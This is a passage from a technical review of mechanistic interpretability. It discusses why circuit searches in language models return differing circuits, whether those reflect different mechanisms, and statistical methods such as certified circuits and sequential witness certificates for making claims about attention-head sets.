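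The number of acceptable models found in a fixed number of training runs depends on what researchers vary between runs. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets. In each pool they varied only the starting weights, the order of the training data or the neurons randomly switched off during training. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer networks that met the accuracy standard than varying either of the other two, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases.

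A larger collection of circuits may contain less variety than a smaller one. Fifty circuits found by running ACDC with the heads in different orders could all be nearly the same, while five found with different objectives could have almost nothing in common. Counts from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies varied the same part of the search and used the same rule for telling circuits apart.

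## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits with almost no edges in common may still perform the same computation. Here, a mechanism is the series of steps the intact model takes to reach its answer, such as finding the repeated name and suppressing it. A circuit is only the set of edges that a search kept. The low-overlap sheaves in GPT-2 small could therefore reflect several mechanisms or several ways of isolating the same one.

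Experiments that vary the prompts suggest that a different circuit only sometimes means a different mechanism. Changing how common the words in a prompt are changes the circuit that a search returns, with little sign that the model works differently. Changing the structure of the question sometimes does lead the model to use a different computation. The number of edges two circuits share is a poor indicator of whether their mechanisms differ.

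### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that different circuits can reflect one mechanism. Its prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. The researchers kept this task fixed and varied how often the words occur in the model's training data, using four frequency bands with the same mix of word lengths and a control that drew from all four.

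One study ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three independent sets of prompts per condition and producing 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, but the difference was at most 0.032. In Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average overlap (IoU) of only 0.385, so a new sample of prompts changed the circuit almost as much as a new band did.

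To test whether the differences between bands mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. Edges that do something special for rare words should help much more with rare words than with common ones. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the edges' own condition. For Pythia-1.4B it was 73.3/75.6, or 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

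| Model | Overlap within / between bands | Gain on own condition / others (points) | Accuracy of rarer-word circuits on commoner words | Accuracy of commoner-word circuits on rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 / 0.763 | 12.2 / 9.9 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 / 0.557 | 30.4 / 28.2 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 / 0.430 | 45.0 / 43.4 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 / 0.465 | 51.3 / 48.5 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
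| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 / 0.366 | 75.6 / 73.3 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

The shared edges can also be interpreted as a copying mechanism. In a well-known two-step process, one head records which word came before each word, and a later head uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The edges common to all conditions contain between 85% and 100% of this mechanism. In the four larger models, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the fully shared edges lack.

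The last two columns of the table give less support to the idea that the circuits are interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with more common words solve only 71.7% of the prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rarer-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. That is plausible, but it means some of the extra edges matter more for rare words. Edges also have a small advantage on their own band, of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which is statistically significant in every model. This advantage disappears when the researchers set ablated signals to zero, but in the three largest models zero ablation leaves almost no gain on any band, so there is little to compare.

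A separate test swapped the model's internal state at the last word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. But this result is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By that layer, the model has probably already computed its answer. Two different mechanisms would also pass this test if they represent their answers in the same form.

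Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on a grammar task, where the model chooses between "is" and "are". Edges found for one frequency band again helped nearly as much on the others, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%. The low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger this time, and in four of the five models circuits transferred better from common words to rare ones than the reverse. This supports their view that the asymmetry in the copying task isn't a general effect of word frequency.

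### What the usual evaluation hides

Many studies would have missed these differences between circuits because their evaluations keep more of the model active than the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the search chose one, source-level evaluation leaves the other 99 active.

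Pythia-1.4B solves about 12% of the copying prompts with only the edges common to all conditions, and about 97% when every other outgoing edge of the same components is switched back on. The gap is smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 percentage points.

Source-level evaluation therefore makes an incomplete circuit look nearly faithful. It also treats two circuits as identical if they use the same source components, even if they share no edges. Its results can support the conclusion that the heads suffice for the task, but not that the particular connections in the diagram do.

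### Agreement produced by a tie-break

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested whether circuits with different edges still agree on the important heads. They used transformers trained to choose the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and compared an ordinary dense model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero.

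The researchers grouped connections by layer, type and role, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups in each model. On prompts that both models solved, the overlap between these groups was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline that favoured high-scoring groups. The ten top-ranked attention heads overlapped much more, at 0.666. An abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* dated 21 July 2026 describes the set of selected heads as stable.

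The full text shows that this stability came from how the procedure broke ties. Many heads had the same score, and the procedure selected among them in list order, so it tended to select the same positions in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Another ranking, based on gradients and without ties at the cut-off, gave an overlap of 0.006, about what two random sets of ten heads out of 1,024 would produce.

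Even a high overlap that doesn't depend on ties may be barely above chance. When the researchers repeated the search on the same model, the connection groups overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but at 75% sparsity random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Chance overlap can be this high when there are few groups to choose from. For example, two random sets of ten groups out of twelve overlap by 0.72 on average.

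The low overlap between the dense and sparse models doesn't establish that they solve proofs differently either. The models were trained separately, so a head in one need not correspond to the head with the same number in the other. In an example from Sheng and Fu, both models follow the same broad path with different components. Attention selects earlier information and writes it into the residual stream, and MLPs then raise the score of the right command. This suggests a common mechanism, but the description is general enough to fit many ways of solving the task.

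### When one dataset contains several mechanisms

A single circuit can also hide real differences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this by mixing two unrelated tasks in one dataset. One task is adding two numbers. The other is entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the object in a given box. The researchers ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges. Faithfulness is again 0 with every edge ablated and 1 for the full model, though a circuit can score below 0.

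| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works on both addition and entity binding, although neither task's separate circuit works on the other task. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It looks like two circuits joined together, but its faithfulness scores don't show this.

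The study then looked for the same problem within single tasks by varying the prompts' wording, complexity or subject matter. A circuit transfers if it works on another variant of the task about as well as that variant's own circuit does, within a margin for sampling noise. The table shows the number of pairs of variants across GPT-2 small and two larger models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
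|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, because neither circuit transfers to the other variant. The 86 pairs with one-way transfer are harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs and more, or the two may use different mechanisms that share some parts. A circuit can lose much of its faithfulness on another variant. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found by asking about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

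Bayat Makou and colleagues attributed one-way transfer in the word-frequency experiments to circuit size, but that doesn't explain it here, because every circuit keeps the same share of edges. The search method could still be responsible, since EAP-IG may leave out edges that add little on the first variant but that the second needs, even if the model processes both in the same way. A failed transfer shows that the selected edges are not enough for the new prompts. It would take further experiments on the intact model to show that the model processes those prompts differently.

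Edge overlap would have been almost useless for predicting these results. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. Circuits with an overlap of about a half can therefore transfer completely, and in the copying experiments circuits with even lower overlaps did.

Wu and colleagues also found that rephrasing prompts changes the circuit, which they attribute to different sentence templates activating different circuits in the model. They argue that no circuit can explain a model's behaviour on a whole task, because a task can appear in countless templates. However, the mixed dataset suggests that a search given several templates may find one circuit that works on all of them. That circuit may still be a collection of mechanisms, and it may fail on an untested template.

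*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* groups the prompts before searching for circuits, to avoid merging mechanisms. For each prompt, its method marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total edge score. It then compresses these marks to 20 numbers per prompt, clusters the prompts with a standard algorithm, and finds a circuit for each cluster.

When prompts from different tasks were mixed, clustering produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs without transfer, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in only two of the seven. But for the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right, because differently worded prompts can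 have different edge scores for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.

### Backup heads

Some circuits describe something the intact model can do but normally doesn't. Suppose that head A copies the right name to the output, and head B copies it only if A's signal is missing. If a and b are 1 when the heads are intact and 0 when they are ablated, A contributes a and B contributes b(1 − a). The score on the task is

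a + b(1 − a) = a + b − ab.

The score is the same as in the earlier toy case, where either of two edges is enough. Ablating the heads in every combination therefore gives the same results whether both heads do the computation in the intact model or only one does, with B inactive.

If head B is a backup for head A, a search that removes one head at a time still keeps whichever of the two it tests second. The circuit with B then describes how the model works after A is removed, so comparing it with the circuit that contains A would wrongly suggest that the intact model has two active mechanisms.

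Wang and colleagues saw this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small when other heads took over the copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others, who named it the Hydra effect. A researcher can distinguish a backup from a parallel route by measuring how much B writes towards the answer in the intact model. A backup should contribute much less there than it does after A is ablated.

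### Edges that survive every setting

Some researchers deal with this variation by keeping only the parts of a circuit that don't change. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the parts that remain when the settings controlling how much to prune are varied. It starts from an attribution graph, which describes how a model processes one prompt. Most of the graph's nodes are features that an auxiliary network extracts from the model's activations, and its weighted edges represent the nodes' direct effects on one another.

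CIRCUS prunes this graph with B different pairs of thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges. If E⁽ᵇ⁾ is the set of edges that survive pruning b, the stability score of edge e is

s(e) = (number of prunings b for which e is in E⁽ᵇ⁾) / B.

Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Those with scores of at least 0.5 but below 1 are "contingent", meaning possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise.

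If each threshold setting keeps all the edges from the previous one and adds more, the edges that survive every setting are just those of the strictest. To avoid this, Parekh combines strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and the reverse. With nine such combinations, the core matched a single setting on only 8 of 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B, whereas with three nested settings it did so on all 50.

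The core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least one setting, but it retained 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. On 47 of the 50 Gemma prompts, it retained more weight than the same number of edges chosen by influence. This is less impressive than it looks, because the edges with the largest weights retain the most weight by definition, so the other method must have ranked edges by some other measure of influence. On 13 of the 50 prompts, the core did no better than edges drawn at random from the larger set.

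Parekh's test on 20 prompts is more informative. Copying the core's activations from one prompt into another moved the output towards the first prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. But an edge's stability score only weakly predicted the approximate effect of ablating it, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

Parekh points out that CIRCUS has no formal guarantee. Stability selection, the statistical method that inspired it, can limit the rate of false discoveries under certain assumptions, but a hand-picked set of thresholds doesn't satisfy them. A score of 1 means an edge survived all the chosen settings. Every setting prunes the same attribution graph, so an error in that graph can survive them all.

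### A guarantee against changes to the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do offer a guarantee, which concerns the examples used to find the circuit. Their method works with any search procedure:

1. Make 1,000 random subsamples of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on every subsample and record how often it selects each component or edge.
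3. Certify a component as "in" if the search selects it with a probability above a threshold τ, and as "out" if the search leaves it out with a probability above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

Because 1,000 subsamples give only an estimate of these probabilities, the method uses a cautious lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. The decisions are then safe against up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and

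r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

The formula holds because an edit can affect only the subsamples that contain the edited example. A subsample omits all r edited examples with probability pʳ, so the edits can change a component's selection probability by at most 1 − pʳ. If the selection probability started above τ and 1 − pʳ is at most τ − 0.5, it stays above 0.5.

For images, the researchers used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. Since log 0.55/log 0.6 = 1.17, r is 1 and the guarantee covers a change to a single image. They report guarantees for up to 59 edits in other experiments, but under the formula, covering 59 edits requires deleting more than 98.8% of the examples on average.

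The formula guarantees only that the majority decision stays the same on the edited dataset. The theorem in the paper states that the method itself would make the same decision, which is slightly more than this argument supports. Suppose a search always selects a component unless the sample contains one unusual image. If the original dataset lacks that image, the selection probability is 1 and the method certifies the component as "in". Adding the image puts it in 40% of the subsamples, so the probability falls to 60%. The component still wins a majority vote, but the method would now abstain because 60% is below the 95% threshold.

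| Network and data | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit: accuracy (share kept) | Certified circuit: accuracy (share kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% (70.0%) | 95% (33.6%) |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs | 7% | 60% (40.0%) | 94% (34.2%) |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 100% | 100% (30.0%) | 100% (12.9%) |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 100% | 100% (4.0%) | 100% (1.0%) |

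For GPT-2 small, certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones with far fewer edges. In the image experiments, certified circuits were 94% accurate on the difficult photographs and the full model only 7%, so the circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score. The high accuracies may therefore partly reflect a bias towards one answer.

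Certification also can't correct a bias that every run shares. Suppose heads 3 and 7 in one layer are interchangeable, and a search tests higher-numbered heads first. It removes head 7 and keeps head 3 on every subsample. Anani and colleagues' method would certify head 3 as "in" and head 7 as "out". Testing the heads in the opposite order would reverse both certificates, so agreement between the runs is no evidence that the model relies more on head 3. The guarantee holds in each case, because it means only that small edits to the data won't change what this particular search usually does.

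### Telling one mechanism from two

Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a good first test, but researchers need to know whether it can detect two mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this with small transformers that learned two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablating the attention heads in the layers after the first impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse.

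The researchers then applied the same search and transfer tests as in the word-frequency experiments. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −6%, compared with 81% to 97% between frequency bands in the copying task. This makes it less likely that the tests missed a large difference between rare and common words. They could still miss a subtler difference in a pretrained model, especially because each circuit keeps or drops an edge at all word positions at once.

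Removing selected components from the full model is a useful complement to running a circuit in isolation. In the sparse proof model, Sheng and Fu removed components that belonged to the circuits for combined proofs but not to those for the simpler proofs they build on. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. Backup heads can hide such effects, so if removing either of two groups alone does no harm, the next step is to remove both together.

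New inputs can help distinguish two possible mechanisms when the mechanisms would give different answers. In the word-copying task, the target always occupies the same position, so a circuit could succeed by copying whatever is in that position without matching the repeated words. Removing the ten filler words changes the distance to the target, so a circuit that always copied from the same distance back would fail. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed them in tests on Pythia-160M, the original circuit still solved 88.9% of the shortened prompts, slightly more than the full model.

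Two mechanisms can also give the same answer to every input, as two sorting algorithms do. To tell them apart, researchers have to swap an intermediate result, such as which name is repeated, from one circuit into the other. They have to do this before the model works out the final answer, and the late-layer swaps between frequency bands were weak on this point.

Comparing two circuits at several levels of detail can then show whether they differ in their edges, their heads or the information the heads carry. Each level needs its own random baseline and a fair way to break ties. Even circuits with exactly the same heads may not use the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and others in which the same head in the indirect-object task keeps its general role but carries different signals for different sentence templates.

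## What can be claimed after a limited search?

When a search returns a circuit that passes its test, researchers know that such a circuit exists, but not yet whether a smaller one would also pass or whether every circuit for the behaviour needs a certain head. Those answers depend on circuits the search never examined. Statistical methods can settle some of these questions, but some take far more experiments than others. In language models, a few hundred experiments are often enough to establish that some set of three heads carries an answer, while establishing that no pair does takes more than 100,000.

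### Existential and universal claims

An existential claim states that some circuit with a given property exists. One example proves it, whether the researcher found the example through a careful search or by luck. A universal claim covers all circuits, so a single counterexample refutes it and a proof has to rule out every alternative.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
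| This circuit suffices | Testing this circuit | Testing this circuit |
| Some set of at most three heads suffices | One such set | Ruling out every set of up to three heads |
| No smaller circuit suffices | Ruling out every smaller circuit | One smaller circuit |
| This head is necessary | Ruling out every circuit without the head | One circuit without the head |
| The model has no such mechanism | Ruling out every form the mechanism could take | One instance of the mechanism |

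Many ordinary statements about circuits combine a claim that one exists with a claim that others do not. "The smallest circuit has three heads" means that some set of three heads suffices and that no smaller set does. "The circuit for this task" implies that this circuit works and that no other does. A search usually supports only the claim that a working circuit exists.

"Necessary" is especially ambiguous, because removing a component can break one circuit or even the full model while other circuits work without it, as in the six-node network in the third section.

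Even the claim that one circuit suffices goes beyond the evidence, because it covers untested prompts. Researchers can draw test prompts at random from a stated source and use ordinary statistics to generalise to other prompts from that source, but they have no comparable way to draw circuits at random from the set of faithful circuits.

### The case for claiming less

These difficulties suggest that researchers should limit universal claims to the circuits that their search could have found. The argument runs as follows:

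1. A universal claim about circuits is true only if no faithful circuit is a counterexample.
2. A limited search examines a tiny share of the subgraphs and can return only circuits in its recoverable set.
3. If the search finds no counterexample, this is evidence about the circuits it cannot reach only if something connects them to the ones it can.
4. Researchers seldom know of such a connection in a large language model.
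5. They should therefore claim only that a stated procedure, within a stated budget, found no counterexample.

The argument depends mostly on the need to connect what the search can reach with what it cannot. A complete count removes this need, and a lower bound from blocking sets provides the connection if the faithfulness test is monotonic. With current methods, researchers seldom have either for a language model, but that could change.

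The conclusion of a limited search has to be about the circuits it returned. "No smaller circuit is recoverable" is a claim about every circuit the search could return, and a few runs may not return them all.

The obvious objection is that such findings describe the tool, not the model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability only if it is about the neural network itself, not the sampling method or other properties of the surrounding system. By "sampling method" they presumably mean how words are chosen from the model's predictions, but a search algorithm is also outside the network.

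Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that rule out many possible observations. The statement "Our search found no smaller circuit" rules out very little, because it remains true even if another team finds a smaller circuit using a different search algorithm.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to existential claims, because if a circuit passes its test, that is a fact about the model however the researcher found the circuit. Researchers can often limit a universal claim to a kind of circuit instead of to a search procedure. For example, "No pair of heads suffices" doesn't cover larger sets, but it is a claim about the model, and any method could confirm or refute it.

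Researchers can also put forward a universal claim, such as "no smaller circuit exists", as a conjecture. It provides a testable prediction, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi require of any valid explanation. A search that finds no smaller circuit is then a failed attempt to refute the conjecture, and the attempt is stronger with a larger budget, such as one that lets researchers test a million circuits rather than 100.

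A failed search is more informative if researchers know how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a call for shared guidelines, recommends testing methods on InterpBench, which it describes as 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. Suppose a search finds the known circuit in 95% of such models, and a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a similar circuit exists in a new model. A failed search should lower that probability to about 5%. If the search finds the circuit in only half of the test models, the probability should fall only to 33%. These figures assume that circuits in the new model are as easy to find as those in the test models, which may not be true.

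### Testing a circuit without searching for others

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed five tests for a circuit that someone has already proposed. The tests compare the circuit with the full model or with random alternatives. Unlike the completeness check by Wang and colleagues, they don't search the space of circuits.

| Test | What it compares | Result expected from a good circuit |
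|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit's and the full model's scores on each prompt | Each outscores the other about equally often |
| Independence | The scores of the full model and of the model without the circuit | The two sets of scores are statistically unrelated |
| Minimality | The effect of removing one of the circuit's edges and of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit | Each of the circuit's edges matters more than most of the random edges |
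| Sufficiency | The faithfulness of the circuit and of random circuits | The circuit is more faithful than most random ones |
| Partial necessity | The damage from removing the circuit and from removing random circuits | Removing the circuit usually does more damage |

The minimality test needs a standard for how much removing an irrelevant edge changes the score. The researchers assumed that a random path added to the circuit would be irrelevant, so they repeatedly added such a path, removed one of its edges and recorded the change. An edge of the circuit counts as unnecessary if there is good evidence that its effect isn't larger than 90% of these changes.

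Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two from transformers built to run a known program fitted the criteria well. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. The circuits for the indirect-object and later-year tasks failed all three of the stricter tests (equivalence, independence and minimality). The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Even so, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

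A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data provide no strong evidence against it, so a poor circuit can pass if it is tested on too few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

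The minimality test examines one edge at a time, so it can't detect superfluous parts whose effects cancel out. A node version of the test would pass the five-node circuit in the six-node network, even though one node is enough. Because the tests avoid a search, they can't rule out a smaller circuit.

Ordinary tests are also unreliable when a researcher checks the results after every batch of prompts and stops as soon as they look good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The method also requires researchers to state precisely which distributions of inputs and interventions the reported score averages over. When Asiaee applied it to indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small and to models of MNIST classifiers, some apparent differences between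 methods lacked statistical support.

### How a certificate works

He et al. extend this approach from one circuit to claims about many possible circuits. As in their study of GPT-2 models, each experiment swaps the outputs of a set of heads at the last token between two prompts. The swap succeeds if the model then ranks the other prompt's answer above the original one. A typical claim is that there is a set of at most three heads for which the swap succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs. A certificate is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert such a claim. If the claim is false, the chance of ever asserting it under this rule is at most α, which they set to 5%.

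The method resembles a series of bets. Suppose a researcher wants to show that one particular set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. She starts with an evidence score of 1. After each success she multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and after each failure by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average factor is

0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score doesn't grow on average. If the true rate is lower, the average factor is below 1. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The researcher can therefore check it after every experiment and assert the claim once it reaches 20. If the true rate is 95%, this takes about 180 experiments on average.

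In general, if the threshold is τ and a set S has succeeded s times in N experiments, a bet on a success rate of q gives the score

Λ = (q/τ)ˢ · ((1 − q)/(1 − τ))ᴺ⁻ˢ.

The researcher doesn't know the best value of q in advance, so the method spreads its bets over τ + (1 − τ)/2, τ + (1 − τ)/4, τ + (1 − τ)/8 and so on. With a threshold of 0.90, these values are 0.95, 0.925 and 0.9125. The full statistic, for K candidate sets, is

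E = (1/2K) · Σ [U(S) + Σ Λ(S, ℓ) / (ℓ(ℓ + 1))],

where the outer sum runs over the candidate sets and the inner one over the bets ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. U(S) is another measure of the evidence for S, which works well for sets far above the threshold. The researcher asserts the claim when E reaches 1/α.

He and colleagues call this a witness certificate, because an existential claim needs only one set, the witness, to exceed the threshold. Averaging the scores keeps the error guarantee, because if none of the scores is expected to grow, their average isn't either. With 470 candidates, a single good set needs a score of about 9,400 by itself instead of 20, or twice that with the ½ in the formula. But the score grows exponentially, so reaching 9,400 takes only about three times as long as reaching 20.

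Multiplying the evidence from all the candidates, a more obvious approach, wastes experiments because each set below the threshold tends to lower the product, even though the claim doesn't depend on those sets. In the GPT-2 models, multiplying took 5 to 143 times as many experiments as averaging. A third method, which tests each candidate separately against a stricter standard, took 0.7 to 1.5 times as many experiments as the witness certificate. The saving therefore comes mainly from looking for a single witness, not from the details of the formula.

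### Why the order of the candidates matters

In a larger model, listing every candidate is impossible. He and colleagues' claims covered up to 10²⁶ sets, and if all had equal weight, a witness would need an enormous score. They instead used a search to propose candidates and gave the jth proposal a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)). The weights (½, ⅙, 1/12 and so on) sum to less than 1 however long the list becomes. To certify the claim by itself, the first candidate needs a score of 40, the second 120 and the sixth 840.

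The number of experiments needed then depends on how early the search proposes a good set, not on how many sets exist. For the claims that He and colleagues certified, equal weights would have required a median of 3.4 times as many experiments.

The guarantee holds however bad the search is, because a candidate's evidence score starts at 1 when the search proposes it. The search may have picked a candidate that was lucky on earlier prompts, but those successes don't count towards its score. The researcher must also fix each candidate's weight when the search proposes it. Otherwise she could wait for the results and give nearly all the weight to the luckiest candidate.

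### Why small gaps are expensive

The number of experiments depends on how far the witness's success rate μ exceeds the threshold τ. With the best possible bet, the logarithm of the score grows in each experiment by an average of

μ · log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)) ≈ Δ² / (2τ(1 − τ)),

where Δ = μ − τ is the gap and the approximation holds when Δ is small. A small gap reduces this growth in two ways. The best bet is then close to the threshold, so each result changes the score only slightly. Successes also exceed the break-even rate only slightly. Both effects are proportional to Δ, so the growth is proportional to Δ².

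He and colleagues prove that if a certificate is sure to assert a true claim eventually, the average number of experiments it needs is at least log(1/α) divided by this growth rate. Halving the gap therefore quadruples this minimum. The table gives their results for a recurrent network with a threshold of 0.90.

| Gap to the threshold (percentage points) | Theoretical minimum | Median number of experiments |
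|---|---|---|
| 4 | 293 | 1,280 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 | 21,200 | 83,700 |
| 0.25 | 85,600 | 328,000 |

The effect is just as large in language models. The best trio of heads in GPT-2 small succeeds 90.5% of the time, and certifying that some trio exceeds 90% took a median of 93,916 experiments. In the model with seed 81, the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and certifying the equivalent claim took only 391 experiments. A slightly weaker claim can take far fewer experiments to certify. Lowering the threshold for GPT-2 small from 90% to 86.5% reduced the median to 4,458.

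Researchers commonly just compare the success rate on a batch of prompts with the threshold. He and colleagues tested this practice in the GPT-2 models by placing the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's success rate, so the claim that a set reached it was false. The comparison led to this false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. These errors aren't surprising, because the standard error of a success rate near 90% is 3 percentage points with 100 prompts. The witness certificate produced no false claims in 3,600 trials.

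### Audits of seven language models

The GPT-2 trials used results that the researchers had already computed. They then tested the method in new experiments on seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were completing indirect-object sentences, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour. They did not test every model on every task, which left 16 combinations.

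For each combination, the procedure was:

1. Swap every head separately on 256 prompt pairs, then build larger sets from the heads with the largest effects.
2. Estimate the success rates of the best sets on new prompt pairs, usually 4,000.
3. Record the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted number of experiments before starting the audit.
4. Run live experiments on independently drawn prompt pairs until the certificate asserts the claim or the budget runs out.
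5. Check the certified set on another independent sample.

The researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, and each certification took between 32 and about 45,000 experiments. Every certified set exceeded its threshold in the final check. The researchers had designed their predicted ranges for the number of experiments to contain 80% of outcomes, and the ranges held for 89% of the certified claims.

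The three failures all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. The best candidates succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time, and each audit stopped after 200,000 experiments. The theoretical minimum is about 117,000 experiments for a success rate 0.1 percentage points above the threshold, and over 700,000 for one 0.04 points above it. The failures show that the budget was too small for such narrow gaps, but they don't show that the claims were false.

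A success rate of 220 out of 223 is better evidence that researchers can predict how much compute a certificate will take than that nearly all claims about circuits are true. The researchers registered a claim only if a set had exceeded the threshold by more than 0.2 percentage points in preliminary tests, so they already had good reason to believe it. Many of the claims also overlap. Each combination has seven thresholds and two sizes, and if some set of three heads exceeds a threshold, then some set of at most four heads does too.

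Finding the sets took far more work than certifying them. The searches and preliminary tests used about 8 million swaps, while the 220 certificates took about 340,000 live experiments. Most swaps used less compute than a live experiment because they reused stored activations, but a researcher with limited compute would still have to make most of the cuts in the search.

The certificates also rely on the swap test, which is lenient, so a certified set might not perform the task alone. The guarantee differs from two others with the same name. Anani and colleagues certify that a circuit's structure stays the same under small changes to the dataset, while Hadad and colleagues certify that a given circuit stays faithful under small changes to its inputs.

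### Proving that no smaller set works

To establish that no pair of heads exceeds 90%, He and colleagues reverse the bets and collect evidence against each pair. They drop a pair once its score reaches 20, and assert the claim after dropping every pair. The required score doesn't have to rise with the number of pairs. If the claim is false, at least one pair exceeds 90%, and they can wrongly assert the claim only if they drop that pair. This happens at most 5% of the time, whatever happens to the others.

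The number of experiments still grows with the number of pairs, because each pair needs its own evidence, but most need very little. A set that succeeds 90% of the time would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to drop it. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs, so ruling them all out at two experiments each takes 112,560 experiments. Across the models tested, ruling out every pair took about 110,000 to 330,000 experiments, while ruling out every head individually took 672 to 2,560.

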